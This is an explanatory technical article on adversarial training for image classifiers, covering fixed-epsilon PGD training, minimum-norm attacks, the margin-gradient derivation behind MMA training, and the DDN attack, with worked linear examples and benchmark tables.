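# Minimum-norm attacks in adversarial training and margin maximization

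## Adversarial training and the distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. The classifiers here are neural networks that sort images into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, show a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a network recognises correctly but classifies as a microwave after a faint perturbation. Adversarial training generates such images while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly.

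Standard adversarial training perturbs every training image by up to the same fixed amount. Several groups have instead estimated how far each image is from being misclassified and used that distance to set the size of the perturbation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that after a decade of work on adversarial examples, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

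### Norms and the usual values of epsilon

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a vector added to it. The size of δ depends on the norm. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Epsilon is the largest size that an attacker may use, so a value of epsilon is only meaningful when the norm is specified.

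A few epsilons are customary when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists L-infinity values of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. The denominator comes from 8-bit colour, and 8/255 is the most common of the three. In L2, Rony and colleagues report results at 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

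An L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 allow different changes to a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 0.5, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the customary perturbation budgets. The perturbation is supposed to be invisible, or at least to leave the true label unchanged, but *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) argues that the usual budgets have grown well beyond what is invisible. Some researchers adjust the budget to the data. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its data sets but 3/255 for one set of greyscale images, partly to avoid changing what the images show.

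### Training against a fixed epsilon

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its true class and L for the loss, which grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation within epsilon that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is to choose parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average, and it belongs to the defender.

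Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The L-infinity version runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
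4. Project back: wherever a pixel value has moved more than epsilon from the original, reset it to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the result under its original label.

For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with an epsilon of 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 seven steps of 2/255 with an epsilon of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The MNIST network's robust accuracy was 89.3% against a much longer attack at 0.3, but it fell sharply soon after epsilon passed that training value. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*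 (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) calls this recipe the standard form of adversarial training.

### The margin

The fixed-epsilon objective contains no term for how far an image is from being misclassified. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, put that distance at the centre. If $f_j(x)$ is the score the network outputs for class j, and its answer is the class with the highest score, then the margin of an image x with true class y is

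$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_j f_j(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

For a correctly classified image, the margin is the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the true class ties with another class for the highest score (a tie counts as an error). For a misclassified image, δ = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the margin is zero.

The logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, $f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x)$, whereas the margin is a distance between inputs. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger, but it doesn't change the network's predictions or move the decision boundary. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of the same size as before.

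A linear classifier makes this concrete, because its margin has a formula. Take two classes, with the answer decided by the sign of w·x + b. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the distance from x to the boundary in L2 as

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), with x correctly classified as positive. Then w·x = 6 + 4 = 10, the length of w is 5, and the L2 margin is 10/5 = 2. Moving x directly against w, by subtracting (10/25)·w = (1.2, 1.6), gives the nearest boundary point, (0.8, −0.6), where 3(0.8) + 4(−0.6) = 0. For the L-infinity margin, we divide by the sum of the absolute weights, 7, which gives 10/7, or about 1.43. Doubling w doubles the score to 20 but changes neither distance.

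### Two different attack problems

PGD finds a point of high loss within a given epsilon. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. In the linear example, both move x in the same direction but stop at different places. An attack that maximises the loss with an L2 epsilon of 1 ends at (1.4, 0.2), where the classifier is still right. With an epsilon of 3, it ends at (0.2, −1.4), one unit beyond the boundary. The minimum-norm attack ends at (0.8, −0.6) and doesn't require choosing an epsilon. On a deep network, the boundary is curved, so the two attacks may also go in different directions.

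Rony and colleagues explain why the second problem is harder. Projection can keep δ within epsilon in one quick operation because that constraint involves only δ, but no simple projection can enforce misclassification, which depends on the network's output. Earlier minimum-norm attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's widely used one, replaced this constraint with a penalty for failing to fool the network, weighted by a constant C. The attack fails if C is too small and produces an unnecessarily large perturbation if C is too large. The best C on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so the attack had to search for it each time. The attack often took thousands of iterations, which is far too slow to repeat for every image throughout training. Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), needs as few as 100 iterations.

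*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that minimum-norm attacks are more practical for measurement because one run gives a distance for each image, and sorting the distances gives robust accuracy at every epsilon. A fixed-epsilon attack, used naively, needs a new run for each epsilon.

### Why attacks overestimate the margin

The margin is the length of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A successful attack finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification, but not necessarily the smallest, so the length of that perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. In the linear example, moving x straight down crosses the boundary at (2, −1.5), a distance of 2.5, which proves only that the margin is at most 2.5. Measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may succeed on images that survived this one.

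The gap probably can't be closed in general. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given epsilon is NP-complete for ReLU networks. On very small networks, though, exact methods can find the true minimum, and two groups have used them to check how far off attacks are.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with minima proved by a verification program, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In the 38 of 90 L-infinity cases where the verifier finished, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. The mean gap per case was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best result. Gradient descent had settled in a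 local minimum, and random restarts did not help much. Marro and Lombardi got closer by pooling seven attacks and keeping the best result, which overestimated the distance by an average of 2% to 5% on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These results are encouraging, but they come from networks small enough to verify, and nobody has a comparable check for the much larger networks that most robustness research is about.

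### The average margin is an area

A classifier's robustness curve plots its robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve's height, R(ε), as the share of images whose margin exceeds ε.

The area under this curve is the average margin. To see why, take one image with margin $d_i$ and consider the function that equals 1 while ε is below $d_i$ and 0 afterwards. Its graph is a rectangle of height 1 and width $d_i$, so its area is $d_i$. The robustness curve is the average of these functions over all n images, and the area under an average is the average of the areas:

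$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^\infty \mathbf 1[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i .$$

Misclassified images have to count as zero for this to work. They add nothing to the curve at any epsilon, and nothing to the sum. (An older measure, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), averages the distance needed to change the classifier's answer whether or not the answer was right, so it credits errors with a positive distance.)

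Suppose a classifier has margins of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 on four images, for an average of 0.5. Its curve of robust accuracy against epsilon is 75% up to 0.2, 50% from there to 0.5 and 25% from there to 1.3, so the area under it is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5. A second classifier with a margin of 0.5 on all four images has the same area, but its accuracy is 100% at an epsilon of 0.4, where the first classifier's is 50%, and 0% at 0.6, where the first's is 25%. A larger average margin therefore guarantees a larger area, but not higher accuracy at any particular epsilon.

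The robust accuracy curves of real networks cross in the same way. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks in L-infinity, including one with PGD-style adversarial training and one trained by Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a provable bound on the loss. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network had 62% robust accuracy and the Wong and Kolter network had 57%. The order reversed at larger epsilons, with 32% against 43% at 4/255 and 8% against 27% at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also examined 22 recent conference papers on robustness and found that 12 reported only one epsilon.

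### The case against one epsilon for every image

Ding and colleagues object that a training epsilon is a compromise, since the network lacks robustness if epsilon is too small and loses accuracy if it is too large. Images also differ in how much perturbation they can tolerate, so no single value suits them all.

If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart, their midpoint is D/2 from each, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. No training method can therefore push both margins past D/2. Risse and colleagues measured how far images lie from the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distances range from 3.61 to 18.57. On a set of German traffic signs, the L-infinity distances range from 0.07 to 0.62. At least one margin in the closest pair of signs is therefore limited to about 0.035, barely above 8/255, while the largest distance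 gives a limit nearly nine times as high.

On CIFAR-10, however, the geometric argument is weaker than it first appears. The smallest L-infinity distance is 0.27, and half of that is about 34/255, four times the customary epsilon of 8/255. Pixel distance alone therefore does not prevent a classifier from being robust at that epsilon on all of those images. The objection has to rest on the ambiguity of some images, such as cats that look rather like dogs, and on what a network of limited size can learn. Both grounds are plausible. Ding and colleagues say only that a single epsilon is "likely suboptimal".

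A decent argument for the fixed value is that it matches the test. Robust accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) counts the images with margins above that threshold, regardless of how far above it they are. Raising one image's margin from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the average margin as much as raising ten images' margins from 0.025 to 0.035, but only the second change improves robust accuracy.

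## How a training step can enlarge a margin

Training against a fixed epsilon lowers a loss, and any increase in the margin is a side effect. To enlarge the margin directly by gradient descent, a training method needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the network's weights θ, which is the direction in weight space where the margin grows fastest. Ding and colleagues derived this gradient, which takes little computation once an attack has found the nearest boundary point.

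The margin is hard to differentiate with respect to the weights because it is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and changing the weights changes which perturbations do so. In fixed-epsilon training, the attacker searches the perturbations no larger than epsilon, a set that doesn't depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem then lets the trainer hold the worst perturbation fixed and differentiate the loss there. This simple application of the theorem isn't valid for the margin, where the set does change.

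### Deriving the gradient

Take a correctly classified image x with true class y, and let

$$\ell(\delta,\theta)=\max_{j\ne y} f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta).$$

This loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It is negative where the network is right, zero on the decision boundary and positive where the network is wrong. The L2 margin is then

$$d(\theta)=\min_\delta\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\delta,\theta)=0 .$$

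A Lagrangian turns this into a problem without a constraint by adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, giving $\|\delta\|_2+\lambda\,\ell(\delta,\theta)$. At the shortest successful perturbation δ\*, two conditions hold:

$$\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|_2+\lambda^*\,\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)=0,\qquad \ell(\delta^*,\theta)=0 .$$

The gradient of the L2 norm is a vector of length 1 that points from the image towards the boundary point. The loss rises as δ crosses the boundary, so the loss gradient points the same way. The two terms cancel only if λ\* is negative, and equating their lengths gives $\lambda^*=-1/\|\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)\|_2$.

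Now let the weights move a little. The implicit function theorem guarantees, under assumptions discussed below, that δ\* and λ\* move smoothly with them. By the chain rule and the condition on the left,

$$\nabla_\theta d=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|_2=-\lambda^*\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta).$$

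The matrix ∂δ\*/∂θ describes how the nearest boundary point shifts with every weight, and computing it would be very expensive. But the nearest boundary point stays on the boundary as the weights change, so $\ell(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)$ is zero for all θ nearby. Differentiating that identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)=0 ,$$

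and substituting it into the previous line removes the expensive matrix altogether:

$$\nabla_\theta d=\lambda^*\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)}{\|\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)\|_2}.$$

The margin grows fastest when the weights move to reduce the loss at the nearest boundary point. To do this, one runs a minimum-norm attack and takes a gradient step on the resulting image, using its true label. MMA training is based on this idea.

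### The sign, checked on a linear classifier

Proposition 2.1 of Ding and colleagues' paper has the same formula without the minus sign. Its coefficient is

$$C=\frac{\langle\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|,\,\nabla_\delta \ell\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta \ell\|_2^2},$$

which is positive, since both vectors in the numerator point outwards. As printed, the proposition therefore implies that raising the loss at the boundary point enlarges the margin. That can't be right, and the slip is easy to find. The proof correctly reaches $\nabla_\theta d=\lambda^*\nabla_\theta \ell$, but in its last line it solves the first-order condition for λ\* and drops the minus sign.

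The linear classifier from the previous section confirms this. It had w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), with an L2 margin of 2 and a nearest boundary point at (0.8, −0.6). The loss at a point p is −w·p, so its gradient in w at the boundary point is (−0.8, 0.6), and the length of its gradient in the input is 5. The corrected formula gives

$$\nabla_w d=-\frac{(-0.8,\;0.6)}{5}=(0.16,\,-0.12).$$

Differentiating the known margin w·x/‖w‖ directly gives the same vector, (2, 1)/5 − 10·(3, 4)/125 = (0.4, 0.2) − (0.24, 0.32) = (0.16, −0.12). Adding it to w gives (3.16, 3.88) and raises the margin from 2 to 10.20/5.004, or about 2.04. With the printed sign, w would become (2.84, 4.12) and the margin would fall to about 1.96.

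The error does not harm the method, because in their remark on the proposition Ding and colleagues prescribe gradient descent on the loss, which is the correct direction.

The denominator is the rate at which the score falls towards the boundary. In the same example, the step raises the classifier's score at the old boundary point (0.8, −0.6) from 0 to 0.2. The score falls by 5 for every unit moved towards the new boundary, so the boundary has moved back by 0.2/5 = 0.04.

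The boundary point is a good place to train because the gradient there turns the boundary without rescaling the scores. At the clean image, the gradient of the score with respect to w is x itself, (2, 1), which splits into (1.2, 1.6) along w and (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to it. Moving w along itself multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the boundary where it was. Only the other part turns the boundary, and it is exactly the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Similarly, scaling up the final layer of a deep network changes no prediction, and because the logit margin is zero at a boundary point, the gradient there has no component in the direction of that scaling.

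### What the formula assumes

Ding and colleagues require the nearest boundary point to be unique, the norm and the loss to be twice continuously differentiable around it, and a certain matrix of derivatives to have full rank.

An image that is equally far from two stretches of the decision boundary has no unique nearest boundary point. Its margin is the smaller of the two distances, so a training step that moves one stretch away may still shrink the margin by bringing the other closer.

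In L2, the rank condition fails when the loss has zero slope or when the boundary curves around the image like an arc of a circle centred on the image. In the second case, many boundary points are almost equally near, so a tiny change in the weights can move the nearest point a long way along the arc. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, note that a boundary can curve around the image at its nearest point only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance from the image. They measured curvature for 50 correctly classified test images and found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. This should make the condition easier to meet, but adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, and the condition depends on both curvature and distance.

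The smoothness condition is the one that common networks violate. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Its scores are piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. If the nearest boundary point is inside a flat piece, the L2 formula holds. But the nearest point can also lie on a crease that juts out towards the image, and it stays on that crease if the image moves slightly, so this case is not rare enough to ignore. At the crease, the loss has no single gradient.

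For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result. Within the ball of perturbations no larger than the current margin, the highest loss is zero, and if the nearest boundary point δ\* is unique, the loss reaches zero only there. The ball doesn't depend on the weights, so a version of Danskin's theorem applies, and a small step in a direction that reduces the loss at δ\* also reduces the highest loss in the ball. That highest loss is now negative, so the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, and the margin must be larger than before. The argument assumes that the weights are not already at a local minimum of the loss at δ\*. It shows that a small enough step in some direction enlarges the margin, but it doesn't provide a formula for the gradient.

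The L-infinity norm brings creases of its own, because only the largest pixel change counts and at the nearest boundary point many pixels usually tie for it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, dealt with this case. They showed that at the nearest boundary point, any pixel value that has moved by less than the full distance has a gradient of zero, while for the others the loss rises in the direction they have moved. From this they obtained one formula for every Lp norm with p from 1 to infinity:

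$$\nabla_\theta d=-\frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)}{\|\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

For L2, q is 2. For L-infinity, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Xu and colleagues write the formula with the logit margin instead of the loss, so theirs has no minus sign. In the linear example, the nearest boundary point in L-infinity is (4/7, −3/7), the denominator is 7, and the gradient is (4/49, −3/49), or about (0.082, −0.061). A unit step raises the L-infinity margin from 1.429 to 1.439. The formula still requires the logit margin to be differentiable at the boundary point, so it does not apply if the network itself has a crease there.

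Xu and colleagues also criticise MMA training for treating the denominator as a constant. For a single image, the denominator only changes the length of the step, but in a batch it changes how much each image counts. Suppose the loss has a slope of 5 at one image's boundary point and 0.5 at another's. Reducing the loss by 0.1 moves the boundary back by 0.02 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. A method that ignores the slope gives the two reductions equal weight. It still pushes each image's boundary in the right direction, but the combined step doesn't increase the average margin as fast as possible.

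### When the attack finds only a local minimum

The derivation assumes that δ\* is the shortest successful perturbation, but a real attack may return a longer one. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and add that earlier adversarial training methods have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues showed that their formula remains valid at a boundary point that is only locally nearest. At such a point, the formula describes how fast that stretch of boundary moves, which may differ from how fast the margin changes. For example, suppose a one-dimensional classifier's score for the true class exceeds the other score by 1.25 − |z − c| at an input z, with c = 0.25. The classifier is correct for inputs between −1 and 1.5, so an image at z = 0 has a margin of 1. Suppose also that the attack misses the boundary at −1 and returns the one at 1.5. The training step that reduces the loss there raises c. If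 c rises to 0.35, the boundary at 1.5 moves away to 1.6, but the one at −1 moves closer, to −0.9. The margin shrinks from 1 to 0.9, even though the step follows the formula for the point that the attack returned.

How often this happens depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues used FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly moves to a linear approximation of the boundary while staying close to the original image. In L2, they checked whether the resulting point was nearly on the boundary and whether the line from the image met the boundary at nearly a right angle (a cosine above 0.8 with the boundary's normal). Over 90% of correctly classified images passed. This suggests that the points FAB finds are usually locally optimal, but the boundary at 1.5 in the example above would also pass.

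Even a perfect attack has a related problem, because weight updates come in finite steps. As the boundary moves, the nearest point can jump to a distant part of it. Xu and colleagues add that a locally nearest point can vanish when the boundary changes shape. The gradient holds only at the current weights, so the attack has to find the nearest point again after every step.

### What fixed-epsilon training does to the margin

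Fixed-epsilon training also reduces the loss at a perturbed image, but that image generally isn't on the boundary. Ding and colleagues describe the consequence for a single image under the logit margin loss in Theorem 3.1 of their paper.

Let ρ be the highest loss within epsilon of the image before the training step, and suppose that the step brings the highest loss within epsilon below ρ. The theorem states that the distance from the image to the nearest point with a loss of at least ρ doesn't shrink. Before the step, this distance was at most epsilon. If it had shrunk, there would now be a point within epsilon with a loss of at least ρ, which contradicts the assumption that the step brought the highest loss there below ρ.

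The effect on the margin depends on the sign of ρ, because the margin is the distance to the nearest point where the loss is at least zero.

| Epsilon compared with the margin | Highest loss within epsilon | What the step raises |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Zero or below | A lower bound on the margin |
| Equal | Zero | The margin itself |
| Larger | Zero or above | An upper bound on the margin |

The linear example is too simple to show any harm. The worst points for L2 epsilons of 1 and 3 are (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), which differ from the boundary point (0.8, −0.6) only along w. If b stays at zero, training at any of the three points turns the boundary the same way, and the steps differ only in how much they lengthen or shorten w.

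A one-dimensional case with a different constraint on the weights does show it. Let the loss of an image under a perturbation δ be

$$\ell(\delta)=a(\delta-2)+1 ,$$

where a is the only weight. With a = 1, the loss is δ − 1, so the margin is 1. Changing a tilts this line around the fixed point at δ = 2. With an epsilon of 3, the attacker goes to δ = 3, where the loss is 2 and falls if a falls. A step to a = 0.8 reduces it to 1.8, so by its own objective the training has succeeded. But the loss is now 0.8δ − 0.6, which reaches zero at δ = 0.75. The margin has fallen from 1 to 0.75. Meanwhile the distance to the points where the loss is at least 2 has risen from 3 to 3.25, as the theorem requires, and that distance is only an upper bound on the margin.

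With an epsilon equal to the margin, the attacker stops at δ = 1, where raising a lowers the loss. A step to a = 1.2 increases the margin to about 1.17. An epsilon of 1.5 exceeds the margin but leads to the same step and the same increase. Training with too large an epsilon can therefore still increase the margin, but isn't guaranteed to.

The guarantee for a small epsilon is also weaker than Ding and colleagues' phrase "maximizes a lower bound" may suggest. After a successful step with epsilon below the margin, every point within epsilon is still classified correctly, so the new margin exceeds epsilon, but it may be smaller than the old one. If the line in the example tilts around δ = 0.75 instead of δ = 2, training with an epsilon of 0.5 raises a, and at a = 1.2 the margin has fallen from 1 to about 0.96. Testing only at 0.5 would miss this drop, because the image is still safe there. If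 an image's margin is already below epsilon, the new margin has no such guaranteed minimum.

Most adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. To extend the theorem to this loss, Ding and colleagues replaced the highest wrong score in ℓ with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the wrong scores. This soft version is at least as large as the original and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, or about 2.2 for ten classes. It therefore reaches zero at a smaller distance from the input, which is a lower bound on the margin. Its gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient, so with a suitable step size, cross-entropy training approximately raises this lower bound as long as epsilon is no larger than that smaller distance. This relation does not hold for larger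 epsilons.

The theorem implies that starting with a small epsilon and increasing it gradually should help, because margins are close to zero early in training and a large epsilon exceeds nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity epsilon of 24/255. Training at the full value from the start gave a clean accuracy of 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Raising epsilon linearly from zero over 50 epochs (passes through the training data) gave 58.4%. The result fits the theorem, but a network might also fail at 24/255 because the task is too hard at the start, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

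The theorem also covers only one image at a time. A training step averages over a batch, and a change in the weights that enlarges one image's margin may shrink another's. Xu and colleagues later measured this in real networks by tracking how fast the boundary moved relative to each image.

### Earlier methods based on a linear approximation

Before MMA training, several groups had tried to enlarge margins without locating a boundary point. They built on the support vector machine, a linear classifier chosen to have the largest possible margin. In *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, Matyasko and Chau (2017) generalised that classifier's objective to deep networks and tested the result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

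The usual approximation treats the network as linear around the clean image. If the logit margin there is φ(x), a linear function with the same slope reaches zero at a distance of

$$\hat d=\frac{\varphi(x)}{\|\nabla_x\varphi(x)\|_q},$$

with q related to the norm as before. For a linear classifier, this is the exact margin formula given earlier.

Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss on this estimate in 2018. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes how it works. The loss penalises an image by how far its estimated margin falls below a chosen minimum, and either sums the penalties over all the wrong classes or takes the largest. The estimate is negative for a misclassified image, so the penalty also pulls the image towards the correct side of the decision boundary. Differentiating the full estimate would require second derivatives of the network. Elsayed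 and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding, so they treated the estimate's denominator as a constant during the weight update.

That shortcut makes the training step less efficient even in the linear case, where the estimate is exact. Freezing the denominator at 5 changes the gradient in w from (0.16, −0.12) to x/5 = (0.4, 0.2). The component of this new gradient along w has length 0.4 and doesn't change the margin. Only the perpendicular component, of length 0.2, increases it. A step of size 1 gives w = (3.4, 4.2). With the old denominator, the margin would appear to be 11/5 = 2.2, but it is actually 2.04, no larger than after a correct step less than half as long.

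The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is also poor for a deep network. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10 and used numerical optimization to find the nearest boundary points. Several optimizers almost always gave the same answer, so it is a reasonable approximation of the true minimum. The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about two for distances below 0.01, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for larger distances. An error that large means the logit margin falls much more slowly on the way to the boundary than its slope at the image implies.

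The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until they reached the boundary, and the distance they travelled averaged 1.06 times the true distance. For 7% of the images, this line left the range of valid images before crossing the boundary. The angle between the gradient and the true shortest direction also tended to grow with distance. Their network was small and took 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of raw pixels, so the exact factors may not carry over to the networks used in robustness research.

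The linear estimate can also be too large, which is worse for a defence. If the logit margin along a line from the image is 1 − 0.1δ − 0.9δ², the boundary is at δ = 1, but the slope at the image is only 0.1, so the estimate is 10. A training loss that penalises small estimates would not penalise this image. It might even cause such overestimates, since a network can raise the estimate by becoming flatter near its training images without moving the boundary. Ding and colleagues likewise attribute the inaccurate estimates to the reliance on local information, and they judged that none of these methods had achieved strong robustness.

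Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, repeated the linear step to get closer to the nearest boundary point. They used DeepFool, an attack that moves to the linearised boundary, computes a new linear approximation there and moves again until the prediction changes. DeepFool needed about one to three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues used the length of the total perturbation as the margin estimate and differentiated it in full, including the second derivatives that Elsayed and colleagues had avoided.

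On MNIST, a small network had a clean error rate of 1.79% with ordinary training, 1.46% when Yan and colleagues treated the input gradients as constants, and 0.90% when they differentiated through those gradients too. When their training objective weighted every image's margin equally, the error rate rose to 2.26%, which they attributed to images already far from the boundary dominating the objective. An exponential weighting that favoured small margins reduced it to 0.94%.

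These gains are in clean accuracy, which Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve, and they are weaker evidence about robustness. The average L2 margin of the same MNIST network rose from 0.76 to 1.90, but that of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.16 to 0.24. Yan and colleagues measured both margins with DeepFool, the attack they had trained against, and a stronger attack could find shorter perturbations.

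## Training on perturbations found by the DDN attack

Training at the nearest boundary point requires an attack that finds short perturbations and is fast enough to run on every image at every training step. DeepFool was fast but often found longer perturbations than necessary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack found shorter ones but was slow. Rony and colleagues designed DDN to find short perturbations quickly, then trained networks on the images it produced.

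### The cost of the Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow mainly because it has to search for a suitable penalty weight C for each image. Rony and colleagues ran it in its usual configuration, with nine search steps for C and up to 10,000 iterations in each. They compared it with 100 iterations of DDN on 1,000 images from each data set. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.)

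| Data set | Attack | Gradient computations | Time for 1,000 images | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 857 s | 1.396 |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.5 s | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 1,793 s | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 4.7 s | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 127,756 s | 0.469 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 594 s | 0.383 |

DDN's perturbations were 4% longer on MNIST and shorter on the other two data sets, although it failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images.

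CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At the speeds in the table, attacking each of them once would take about 25 hours with Carlini–Wagner and four minutes with DDN. Thirty epochs would take a month with Carlini–Wagner and two hours with DDN. These estimates are for a small network on one graphics card and exclude the time for updating the weights.

Stopping the Carlini–Wagner attack early doesn't solve the problem, because the attack then finds larger perturbations. Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations, either with one fixed C or with four search steps of 25 iterations, and tuned its settings separately for each data set. On CIFAR-10, the mean norm rose to 0.173 with the fixed C and 0.192 with the search, and on ImageNet to 0.99 and 1.58. DDN's mean norm on ImageNet was 0.38, with the same settings it had everywhere else.

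### One iteration of DDN

DDN uses the gradient to choose the perturbation's direction and a separate rule to choose its length. It has no penalty term and no C. The attack starts at the clean image with a target norm ε of 1. This ε is a search variable that changes at every iteration, not the attacker's budget. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, and rescale it to length α.
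2. Add this step to the current perturbation.
3. If the current image, before the step, already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, which projects it onto the sphere of radius ε around the original image.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. Rony and colleagues also round to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

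After the last iteration, the attack returns the shortest perturbation that made the network misclassify the input. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, so the direction changes a lot at first and very little at the end.

A trained network often gives the true class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy loss starts near zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The length of the gradient changes with it, which makes it hard to find a step size that works throughout. DDN's rescaling in the first step avoids this problem by keeping only the gradient's direction.

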